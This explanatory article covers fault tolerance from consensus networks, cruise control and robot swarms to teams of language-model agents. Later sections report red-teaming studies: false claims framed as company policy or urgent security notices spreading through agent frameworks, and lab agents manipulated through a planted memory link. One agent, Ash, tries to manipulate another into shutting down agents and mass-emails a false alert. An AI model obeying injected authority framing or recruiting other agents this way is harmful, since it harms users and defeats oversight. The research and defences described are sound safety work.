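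Whether one faulty member can mislead the group depends on the network's robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Such an agent can discard r − 1 outside reports and still use one. The eight-agent network is not 3-robust, because no agent in either group has three neighbours outside its own group.

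A stricter version counts how many agents have these outside links, since the only one that does might itself be faulty. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups, either every agent in one of them has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s agents across the two groups do. LeBlanc and colleagues show how much robustness the defence needs:

| Faulty agents | Robustness needed |
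|---|---|
| At most F in the whole network, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, which is both necessary and sufficient |
| At most F among the neighbours of any healthy agent, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient, and at least (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| At most F in the whole network, able to send different values to different neighbours | The healthy agents alone must form an (F + 1)-robust network, which is both necessary and sufficient |

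Checking whether an existing network is robust is difficult because the definition covers every pair of groups of agents. There are about 2.4 million such pairs in a network of 14 agents and more than 10²³ in a network of 50, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method. Building a robust network from the start is much easier. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust if each new agent listens to at least r + s − 1 existing ones. To tolerate one faulty robot that sends everyone the same value, engineers could start with three robots that all hear one another and have each new robot listen to any three already in the group. Fifty robots would then need 147 one-way links, compared with 2,450 if every robot listened to every other.

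Agents that know the layout of the whole network can use more elaborate methods, but these also have a limit. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), if removing 2F or fewer agents can split a network, some set of F faulty agents acting together can prevent agreement on certain functions of the starting values, whatever method the others use. Removing two robots can split a ring, so no method fully protects a ring from even one faulty member.

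### When a faulty agent sends different values to different neighbours

If a robot broadcasts by radio, all its neighbours normally receive the same value. If it sends each neighbour a separate message, a fault can make it send 1 to one neighbour and 2 to another. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault.

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three processors are not enough to tolerate one faulty one. Before then, engineers had generally assumed that three were enough, according to a later note on the work. Suppose C is faulty and sends 1 to A and 2 to B. When A and B tell each other what they received, A can't tell whether C sent two different values or B is misreporting. B has the same problem, so the two may end up with different values for C, even after further rounds of messages.

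If there is a fourth agent, D, then A, B and D can agree on a value for C. Suppose C sends 1 to A, 2 to B and 1 to D, and each then tells the other two what it received. A now has 1 from C, 2 from B and 1 from D. B has 2, 1 and 1, and D has 1, 1 and 2. The majority is 1 in each case, so all three record 1. If C had sent three different values, none would find a majority, and all three would record the same default.

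In general, n agents can agree despite m faulty ones only if:

n ≥ 3m + 1

A group therefore needs at least four agents if one is faulty, seven if two are, and 31 if ten are. The method that Pease and colleagues give also takes m + 1 rounds of messages. The last row of the robustness table leads to the same minimum. LeBlanc and colleagues show that even a fully linked network of k agents has a robustness of at most k/2, rounded up, so (F + 1)-robustness requires at least 2F + 1 healthy agents, or 3F + 1 agents including the F faulty ones.

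Signed messages remove this limit. If each agent attaches a code that only it can produce and the others can check, a faulty agent may still misreport its own value or refuse to pass messages on, but it can't alter what it relays without revealing its fault. A and B could then compare the two values C signed and conclude that C is faulty. Pease and colleagues add that if the faults are random rather than malicious, a simple code that scrambles the data well enough will do. Such a code could also have exposed the bits that the ARPANET's machines dropped, if the original source had attached it and it had stayed with the update. But a signature proves only who sent a value, so a robot with a frozen sensor can still sign a false reading.

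### Disturbances in a line of cars

In a line of cars, each driver or control system mainly follows the car in front, so a small disturbance can grow without any false report. Suppose the first car briefly slows by 1 m/s and each car behind slows by 1.1 times as much as the one ahead, a gain of 1.1. After twenty cars, the dip is 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 m/s. With a gain of 0.9, it would shrink to 0.12 m/s. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle, so the threshold is a gain of 1 per vehicle, much like the spread threshold for alerts.

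Cars that each behave well alone may still form an unstable line. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review the theory and tests of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses sensors such as radar to keep a car at a chosen distance from the one ahead. In one simple model, each car has a desired time gap T and takes a time τ to adjust its speed. A car following a leader at constant speed returns to the correct distance whatever T and τ are. But a line of such cars is string stable, meaning that disturbances don't grow as they pass down the line, only if T is at least 2τ. A car with τ = 1 second and T = 1.5 seconds would therefore pass a test behind a steady leader but amplify disturbances in traffic.

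Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car through planned speed changes, and the tests covered more than 1,200 miles in total. They fitted a mathematical model to each car at its shortest and longest following settings, where k₁ is how strongly the car responds to an error in its following distance and k₂ is how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

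Combining this model with the general condition in Korbmacher and colleagues, and leaving out sensor delay, gives a simple test for string stability:

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

For the values that Gunter and colleagues published, the left-hand side ranges from about 0.3 to 0.9, so none of the cars comes close to meeting the condition. They respond too weakly for the gaps they keep. At its shortest gap setting, the first model would have to respond to speed differences about three and a half times as strongly to meet it.

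Gunter and colleagues also tested seven identical real cars following an automated leader in a line at 50 mph, all at the shortest following setting. The leader slowed to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead, and the last one slowed to below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in charge. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph along the line, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. In their simulation, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so the fitted models may underestimate the problem.

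Later tests mostly produced similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 drive of nearly 500 km on public roads in which groups of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk a collision. Another analysis found that longer time gaps improved stability. Korbmacher and colleagues say commercial systems are unstable because manufacturers prefer a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) still describes commercial systems as not necessarily string stable.

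It is less clear whether these systems are worse than human drivers, and Gunter and colleagues left that question open. Using data from test tracks in Sweden and Hungary, *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) found that commercial cruise control was unstable, while 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were in the stable range. But people also amplify disturbances. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, 22 drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam with no obstacle.

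### When messages between vehicles help

Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds messages between vehicles, so a car can learn that the leader is braking before the slowdown has passed through the cars between them. Korbmacher and colleagues consider this the most effective solution in theory but doubt that it will be widespread soon.

A car can also combine information from several cars ahead. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) studied four vehicles in which each follower used data from the two ahead. The stability condition limits the gain from each source to one half, so even if both report the same dip, the follower's response is no larger than the dip. The design met this condition in simulation. The limit also gives some protection against false data, because a false dip from one source can cause a response at most half its size.

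Very short gaps between cars remain unsafe even when the cars exchange messages. In simulations for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line of cars at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, but not at gaps longer than 0.4 seconds.

Delayed messages are most dangerous when engineers have relied on fast ones to bring vehicles closer together. Suppose, in the simple model with T ≥ 2τ, that a car with radar alone has τ = 1 second and so needs a gap of 2 seconds. Messages reduce τ to 0.3 seconds, and the engineers shorten the gap to 0.8 seconds, above the required 0.6. If the messages then arrive half a second late, τ rises to roughly 0.8 seconds and the required gap to 1.6. The line now amplifies disturbances because its gap is still 0.8 seconds, whereas cars using radar alone would be 2 seconds apart and stable.

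A false message causes a real disturbance as soon as a car acts on it. If a car wrongly reports that it is braking, its follower slows down, and the cars behind must slow down too. In a string-stable line the slowdown fades as it passes from car to car, but in an unstable one it grows, as any other dip in speed would. Braking without reporting it can be worse, because a follower that relies on messages will brake late and with less room than a car that had used only radar.

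Some designers accept limited growth and restrict the length of the line instead. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps over strict string stability and measures how much each car's peak acceleration exceeds that of the car ahead to find the longest workable line. If the peak grew by 10% per car and the vehicles could brake three times as hard as the leader did, the limit would be eleven followers, because the eleventh would need to brake about 2.9 times as hard as the leader (1.1¹¹) and a twelfth about 3.1 times as hard (1.1¹²).

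### Partly failed robots in a swarm

Robot swarms are groups of simple robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages. Researchers often describe swarms as inherently fault tolerant because the robots are interchangeable and none is in charge. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that people made this claim much more often than they tested it.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, did test it, with ten small wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot flashed an infrared signal. If a robot had gone too long without having to avoid another, it turned towards the estimated centre of the flashes around it, which kept the swarm together. Robots that could detect the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view of it was blocked by others, and this difference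 moved the whole swarm towards the beacon. A single robot couldn't tell where the beacon was, and the method needed at least five robots.

The experimenters then disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. They tested complete failures, in which everything in the robot stopped, and partial failures, in which only the motors stopped and the robot kept flashing in place.

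| Failure | Average time to escape (ten runs each) |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s |
| One complete | 387 s |
| Two complete | 453 s |
| One partial | 879 s |
| Two partial | 1,279 s, in the six runs that succeeded |

A completely failed robot was just an obstacle for the others to drive around. It delayed the swarm by 59 seconds, which is small compared with the variation between runs and may be partly chance. A partly failed robot delayed the swarm by 551 seconds, which is much too large to be explained by chance. Its flashes still marked it as a member of the swarm, so the others kept turning back towards it. This resembles the averaging example, where one value that never moves holds back all the values around it. With two partly failed robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind in the other six.

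Some partial failures did less harm. When robots lost their infrared sensors but could still move, the whole swarm reached the beacon, though more slowly.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated that the time a swarm needs to escape a failed robot grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds for each, because a larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go. A larger swarm also has more failures in that time. They assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing and that a swarm can escape if no more than 10% of its robots fail. The table applies their formula.

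| Robots | Time to escape | Average failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 min | 26 | 10 | Below 0.1% |

Adding robots therefore makes this swarm less reliable, the opposite of what people usually expect from redundancy. The figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from ten robots and use an eight-hour failure time from a study of other machines. More reliable robots would raise the limit considerably. If each ran for 24 hours on average before failing, a swarm of 70 would have about a 90% chance. The result applies to tasks that require robots to work as a team. If each robot could do the job alone, the swarm would lose little more than a stranded robot's own work.

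### Finding the faulty robot

Many swarms detect failures with a time-out, which treats a robot as failed if it doesn't answer a message in time. This works for complete failures but misses the more harmful robot that answers normally but doesn't move. *Bugs with Features* (2025) also warns that a fault may go undetected if an immobile robot keeps broadcasting, and describes an alternative in which robots watch their neighbours and compare each one's movement with that expected of a healthy robot. A robot can then ignore a neighbour that falls behind, regardless of the signals that neighbour sends.

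Intermittent faults are harder to find because they may be gone before anyone checks. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues knew of no earlier method for dealing with them in robot swarms when they wrote *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025). In their system, robots pass position information along chains that lead from a leader. Each robot also sets up a backup path to the leader in advance, which can bypass a faulty robot on the main path. The robot compares the information it receives by the two paths, and if a statistical test indicates that the difference is too large for ordinary error, it uses the backup until the fault clears. For trials with formations of 20 robots, Oğuz and colleagues report high detection accuracy, few false alarms, and no disruption to the formations. However, the method assumes that the leader has no fault. If the leader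 sends a wrong position, both paths will carry the same error.

Some failures develop slowly, as when a motor wears out. Bjerknes and Winfield had suggested that swarms would need something like an immune system, and *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) describes one, based on a model of how antibody populations grow and shrink. With this system, a swarm of foraging robots with gradually worsening faults averaged 70% to 97% of its performance in perfect conditions. In most cases tested, the system also prevented robots from failing while out working.

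Any such detector can also exclude healthy robots by mistake. If a swarm needs five members to find its beacon and has six healthy robots, wrongly excluding two of them leaves too few.

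## Do teams of language-model agents correct errors or amplify them?

Robots in a swarm mostly exchange numbers and simple signals, while agents built on large language models exchange text. A language model's output depends on its context, which is all the text it receives beforehand, including what other agents in its team have written. Suppose a planning agent wrongly states that a program needs version 2 of a library. A coding agent reads the plan and writes code for version 2. A reviewing agent then approves the code because it matches the plan. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the general danger that an unchecked error can travel down a whole chain of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

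A search for the false sentence would miss some of this damage, so Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion depends on the claim being true. The coding agent meets the second test even if its code never mentions a version number.

People build teams of language-model agents partly in the hope that the members will catch each other's mistakes. *ToMAS* (2026) describes the premise as dividing work among specialised roles so that a system can cross-check its own output. Whether this works depends on how the agents share the work. Suppose each agent gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If three agents answer independently and the majority decides, the team is wrong 10.4% of the time. The vote may not help at all if all three read the same false document before answering.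 If the task instead has three steps, and each agent does one unchecked at the same error rate, the task fails 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time.

### Teams compared with a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less computing than the single agent.

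The study tested four team structures. In an independent team, agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets some agents talk directly to each other.

The last column below divides each structure's failure rate by the single agent's, using the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report.

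| Structure | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams could have failed at most 1.9 times as often as the single agent, which already failed 53.4% of its tasks, so the 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows a more general limit for agents that do separate parts of a task. If each of n agents errs independently with the same probability, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. Under those conditions, the teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison, which had up to four agents, could fail at most four times as often.

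The trace-level figure instead estimates how much extra computing work results from coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced while working. It is hard to interpret for independent agents, which exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the same paper's count of error types. Their mistakes do not spread between agents but reach the final output unchecked. Kim and colleagues also report a ratio of failure rates of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above most of the values in the table. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, the trace-level figure did not help predict success (p = 0.66).

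Agents that checked one another corrected a fair number of errors. Teams that used an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where many outputs were numbers that another agent could verify. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents. Hybrid teams had more trouble than single agents with accumulated rounding and conversion mistakes, so adding links among agents did not always improve checking.

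Teams made fewer factual errors but did not solve more tasks overall, since they used much of their budget on coordination. Centralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. In financial analysis, they succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, largely because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, they succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns, while a team used messages to divide up those steps.

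The most reliable pattern was that teams gained little once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Newer models pass that level on more tasks, so the value of using a team for a given task may shrink over time. But two task sets had only 20 tasks per combination, so each of their results is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Failures between agents and failures in the design

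*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of agent teams into 14 types in three groups. The classification is based on an examination of seven team frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six human annotators. A later version of the paper applies it to 1,642 records of teams at work. In the table, the shares for the first two groups come from *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a summary of that work, and the third group's share is the remainder.

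| Where the failure arises | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task or role description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 44.2% |
| Between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, approving wrong output | 23.5% |

About a third of the failures arose between agents. The first group includes more than failures within one agent. An agent that forgets its instructions fails by itself, but an unclear instruction may come from the people who designed the team. A language model also labelled the full set of records, and many of the teams ran on older models such as the GPT-4 series.

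The share of failures of each type also depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private information and act for different people. Some failure types in the earlier classification, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent has its own history. Other failures can happen only when agents have separate information or serve different people.

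A team with a checker can still approve a mistake. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents carrying out diagnostic investigations. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. The wrong approvals may not have caused the failures, since difficult tasks could produce both, but the results are a reason to test the checker separately.

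Discussion can also lead a team to drop a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, whose agents worked in sequence, the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are individual cases, so they are weak evidence of how often either problem occurs.

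### One false claim in six frameworks

Researchers have tested teams with deliberately faulty members since at least 2024. In one such test, Xie and colleagues introduced a single false claim into teams of agents in six widely used frameworks, which are software packages for connecting agents. The teams had three or four agents with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. Xie and colleagues gave the first agent instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then measured the share of agents that adopted the claim.

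| Framework | How the agents pass work | Average share that adopted the claim by the end |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star, with a supervisor in the middle | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star, with a manager in the middle | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh, with a shared conversation | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh, with a shared conversation | 100% |

The claim advanced one agent at a time in the chains, spread to the workers in the stars once the central agent had adopted it, and reached nearly every agent in the meshes within three steps. Every agent adopted the claim even in some teams that had a reviewer or quality-assurance role, so adding a role with that name was not enough to stop it.

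Xie and colleagues planted a claim in every run, so these figures measure how far such a claim spreads once it is present, not how often agents produce one themselves. The claim started in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow, so a team might be more cautious about the same claim in an ordinary message or web page. Xie and colleagues do not name the model the agents ran on, so it is unclear how the results would change with a newer one.

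In the two star-shaped teams, a claim that began with the central agent reached every agent. A claim that began with one worker reached an average of only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One worker is 25% of a team of four, so if these figures count agents in the same way as the first experiment, not even that worker adopted the claim in its output in at least 61% of LangGraph runs. The central agent may not have called on the worker, or the worker may have ignored the claim. The result supports protecting the central agent first, but the central agent blocking claims that workers passed on may explain only part of the difference.

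Xie and colleagues also corrected the claim at different steps in one chain. Agents had done an average of 1.0 round of work based on the claim before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before one at the sixth, so later corrections leave more work to redo. The measurement covers only work done before the correction, so it does not show whether agents also become less willing to accept one.

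### Adoption and recovery rates

Xie and colleagues estimated how readily claims spread by fitting almost the same equation as the epidemic model behind the spread threshold βρ(A) > δ, with a claim in place of an alert. They ran 20 five-round trials with each arrangement of five agents. They used a random codeword in place of a false claim and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the word.

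| Arrangement of five agents | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Share with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

For the star and the mesh, βρ(A) is far above δ, and the codeword spread as the test predicts. The test is of little use for the chain, because the chain has no loops. There, the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a single pass.

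Xie and colleagues also define a risk ratio, βρ(A)/δ, which is of little use to an engineer when δ is close to zero. For the star, δ is zero, so the ratio is undefined. For the mesh, the ratio is about 59, but lowering δ from 0.025 to 0.005 would raise it to 296 while hardly changing what happens in five rounds. They recognise this problem and use the inequality instead, describing the ratio as a theoretical aid, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

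The low recovery rates are weak evidence that agents fail to correct mistakes. A meaningless codeword contains nothing to correct, and five rounds leave agents little time to drop it. When a codeword reached every agent before the fifth round, Xie and colleagues recorded all the agents as affected for the remaining rounds, so those rounds could not show any recovery. They later fitted the model to actual false instructions and again found recovery rates of 0.02 or less, but most of those instructions were worded to make agents comply.

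### Policy notices and urgent warnings

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put the false claim in an ordinary message instead of the agent's instructions. They used data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. The first wording only stated the claim. The second presented it as an official requirement, with phrases such as "per company policy". The third gave an urgent security reason, such as an emergency repair for a nonexistent weakness. The table shows how often the claim affected the team's final result.

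| Wording | CrewAI | The other five frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0% to 3.3% | Usually below 12%, but 46.7% for MetaGPT on mathematics |
| Company policy | 31.7% to 51.7% | 85% to 100% |
| Urgent security notice | 33.3% to 46.7% | 76.7% to 100% |

The plain claims are the clearest case in this work of teams keeping an error out of their results. The figures do not show whether the agents recognised the claim as false or just ignored it as irrelevant. The same teams usually failed when the claim seemed authoritative or urgent. Overall, appeals to urgency were no more effective than appeals to policy. In MetaGPT's data analysis tasks, for example, the security notice succeeded in 76.7% of runs and the policy notice in 98.3%.

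An urgent security notice is an alert, so this result applies to how agents should warn one another. If designers write alerts in forceful language so that other agents act on them, false alerts in the same language will also spread more easily. The wiring alone does not determine how many claims agents adopt. CrewAI and LangGraph connect their agents in similar stars, but LangGraph adopted almost every framed claim and CrewAI adopted fewer.

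### A layer that screens messages

Xie and colleagues then built a screening layer that checks each message between agents before delivery. It splits the message into small factual claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has confirmed. It lets through any claim that follows from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender, with the conflicting evidence, to be rewritten. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

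Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The layer's fastest mode marks these claims as uncertain and passes them on. The middle mode checks them against outside evidence if they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide. The strict mode checks all such claims.

Xie and colleagues state that the layer keeps the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the fastest mode's average across three frameworks; the middle and strict modes average 93% and 94%. Results vary a good deal within those averages, and in LangGraph the fastest mode kept out only 58.3% of claims framed as policy. The averages also include plain claims, which rarely succeeded even without the layer. Excluding them lowers the averages to about 86%, 90% and 93%.

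A simpler defence, having each agent review its own message before sending it, worked in only 32% of runs. Two other safeguards kept the claim out of 76% and 79% of results, but often by stopping the team from finishing. They produced a usable and unaffected result in only 16% and 11% of runs, compared with 88% to 93% for the screening layer.

The layer's protection depends on its ability to stop messages. When Xie and colleagues let it detect false claims but not block them or send them back, it succeeded in 3.1% of runs, hardly better than the 2.2% with no layer. The layer also takes more time than self-review and uses more tokens, the small units in which models process text. For each safe result, the strict mode used about 57,600 tokens and took 218 seconds, the fastest mode used 21,200 and took 150 seconds, and self-review used 12,700 and took 92 seconds. The checks relied on a separate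 language model and a collection of facts that Xie and colleagues had prepared, so the layer may work less well on subjects without such a collection.

### Lost, late and damaged messages

A team can also fail because a correct message never arrives or arrives damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such faults in 100 tasks that included online shopping, website administration, forum questions, software repair and office work. They tested three team structures built with AutoGen, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

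Zhou and colleagues put a fault into every one of these runs, and some of the tasks would have failed anyway, so the four-fifths figure is not the share of real tasks that communication faults ruin. A correct answer can also count as a failure if it lacks the required supporting evidence, as happened in one forum task where three pieces of evidence were missing.

A team's structure largely determined which faults it tolerated. In the sequential team, a worker passed its evidence to a verifier, which passed it to the agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical team, the evidence went to a supervisor. The flat team worked like the sequential one, but the worker's evidence also went directly to the final agent. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

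The second path helped only with faults that occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. When that evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. When the evidence arrived altered, the advantage was 42.3 points. When the original request to the worker was lost, there was no evidence to send by either path, and the teams performed almost equally.

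Agents could also recover from a fault by obtaining the information again. In the website administration tasks, workers consulted a site repeatedly, so they could sometimes replace a lost observation. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 such runs in the sequential and hierarchical teams with one of the models. In 82 runs, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

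The effect of each kind of damage depended on the task. In the flat team, altered content caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Partly missing evidence caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and in every software repair run.

Among the 8,335 damaged-message failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble.

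| Fault | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A missing message usually leaves an agent waiting, which a time-out can detect. But a message that lacks some evidence can still look complete, so the next agent continues with what it has. The flat team's extra path mainly prevented the visible failures. In a matched comparison, it reduced failures from 94.6% to 32.1% of runs, but silent failures only from 17.6% to 16.6%.

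Switching to the flat structure, which adds the second path, helped much more than switching models. Among matched runs with faults, it rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, compared with between 0.2% and 4.5% for switching models. However, the second path carried a copy made before the fault, which a real team might not have. Such a path protects a team from lost messages, but not from evidence that was wrong from the start.

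Zhou and colleagues also tested two repairs. Resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates rescued 67.9% of 106 failures, and checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap between the two. The evidence checks also exposed errors that completion rates did not show. In one test, the flat team completed every task without the checks, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs.

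Fetching the evidence again worked only if the new copy was undamaged. When a sequential team's evidence was corrupted once, these repairs raised successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the same fault also damaged the replacement evidence, all 18 runs failed. The flat team still completed all 18 by using its second path, but it failed every time when the fault reached every path.

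## What happened when AI agents drew each other into harmful action?

In the controlled tests of language-model teams, researchers mostly measured whether a false claim or damaged message spoiled the team's answer. Agents that can also send email, run commands and use outside services can do more harm, because one agent can draw another into a harmful act.

Passing on an error is different from recruiting others to act. If an agent wrongly tells a second agent that a backup has finished, the second may delete the original files, but checking the backup first would prevent the damage. If the first agent instead asks the second to help delete another company's files and explains how, every statement in the message may be true, so checking the facts would not prevent the harm. The harm then depends on whether the second agent is willing to take part. A message can also do both, by giving a false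 claim as the reason to act.

### Six agents in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six agents that ran in February 2026. Four used the language model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory, and access to Discord, a group chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. People started most of the agents' actions, and the set-up went against the software's own security advice not to let several users give an agent orders. A single example of a failure was enough for the study's purpose, so its cases show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

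In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Under that rule each message causes exactly one more, so the branching ratio is 1 and the rule itself never ends the exchange. Shapira and colleagues first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days, but they later reported that it lasted about one hour and ended when the agents turned off the scheduled jobs that kept it going. By then the agents had designed a protocol for coordination, the subject of the opening question. An earlier exchange had looked so much like a runaway loop that the owner shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

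In another exchange, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly described the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to sort it out alone.

Agents also passed on working methods. An agent named Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers, and they worked out a new version of the instructions when the first failed on Mira's machine. Shapira and colleagues point out that unsafe practices can spread the same way. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" on which Ash was to take actions such as getting other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time but always complied once the researcher reworded the instruction.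 It then tried to recruit Flux with several manipulative emails, apparently without success, since the study reports no shutdown.

Ash also gave the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without any instruction to do so from the researcher or in the document. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis, though the study does not report that Jarvis did anything harmful as a result.

The damaging claim about a person came from a researcher who impersonated Ash's owner. She told Ash that "Haman Harasha", the name of a biblical villain, was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and ordered it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message. An unrelated suspension kept Ash from also posting the claim on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The case shows an agent sending out a false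 alert under orders, but not other agents believing or relaying it. In a different test, an agent refused to post a disguised message that researchers had designed to spread from agent to agent. The two messages differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the false alert seemed to come from the owner.

After Ash published an account saying it had deleted a secret at a researcher's request, an agent outside the laboratory put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. No human is known to have prompted the accusation. But the researcher had given Ash the secret herself, and it was still in the mailbox.

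### A warning that may have protected another agent

The clearest protective alert came from Doug. The same researcher had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When their owner reminded both to check their email, each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and, without being told to, warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them to learn about their file systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests.

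The warning came too late for the first request. Shapira and colleagues also found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have followed it after the conversation ended. By contrast, a link stored in Ash's memory kept influencing Ash for as long as it remained there.

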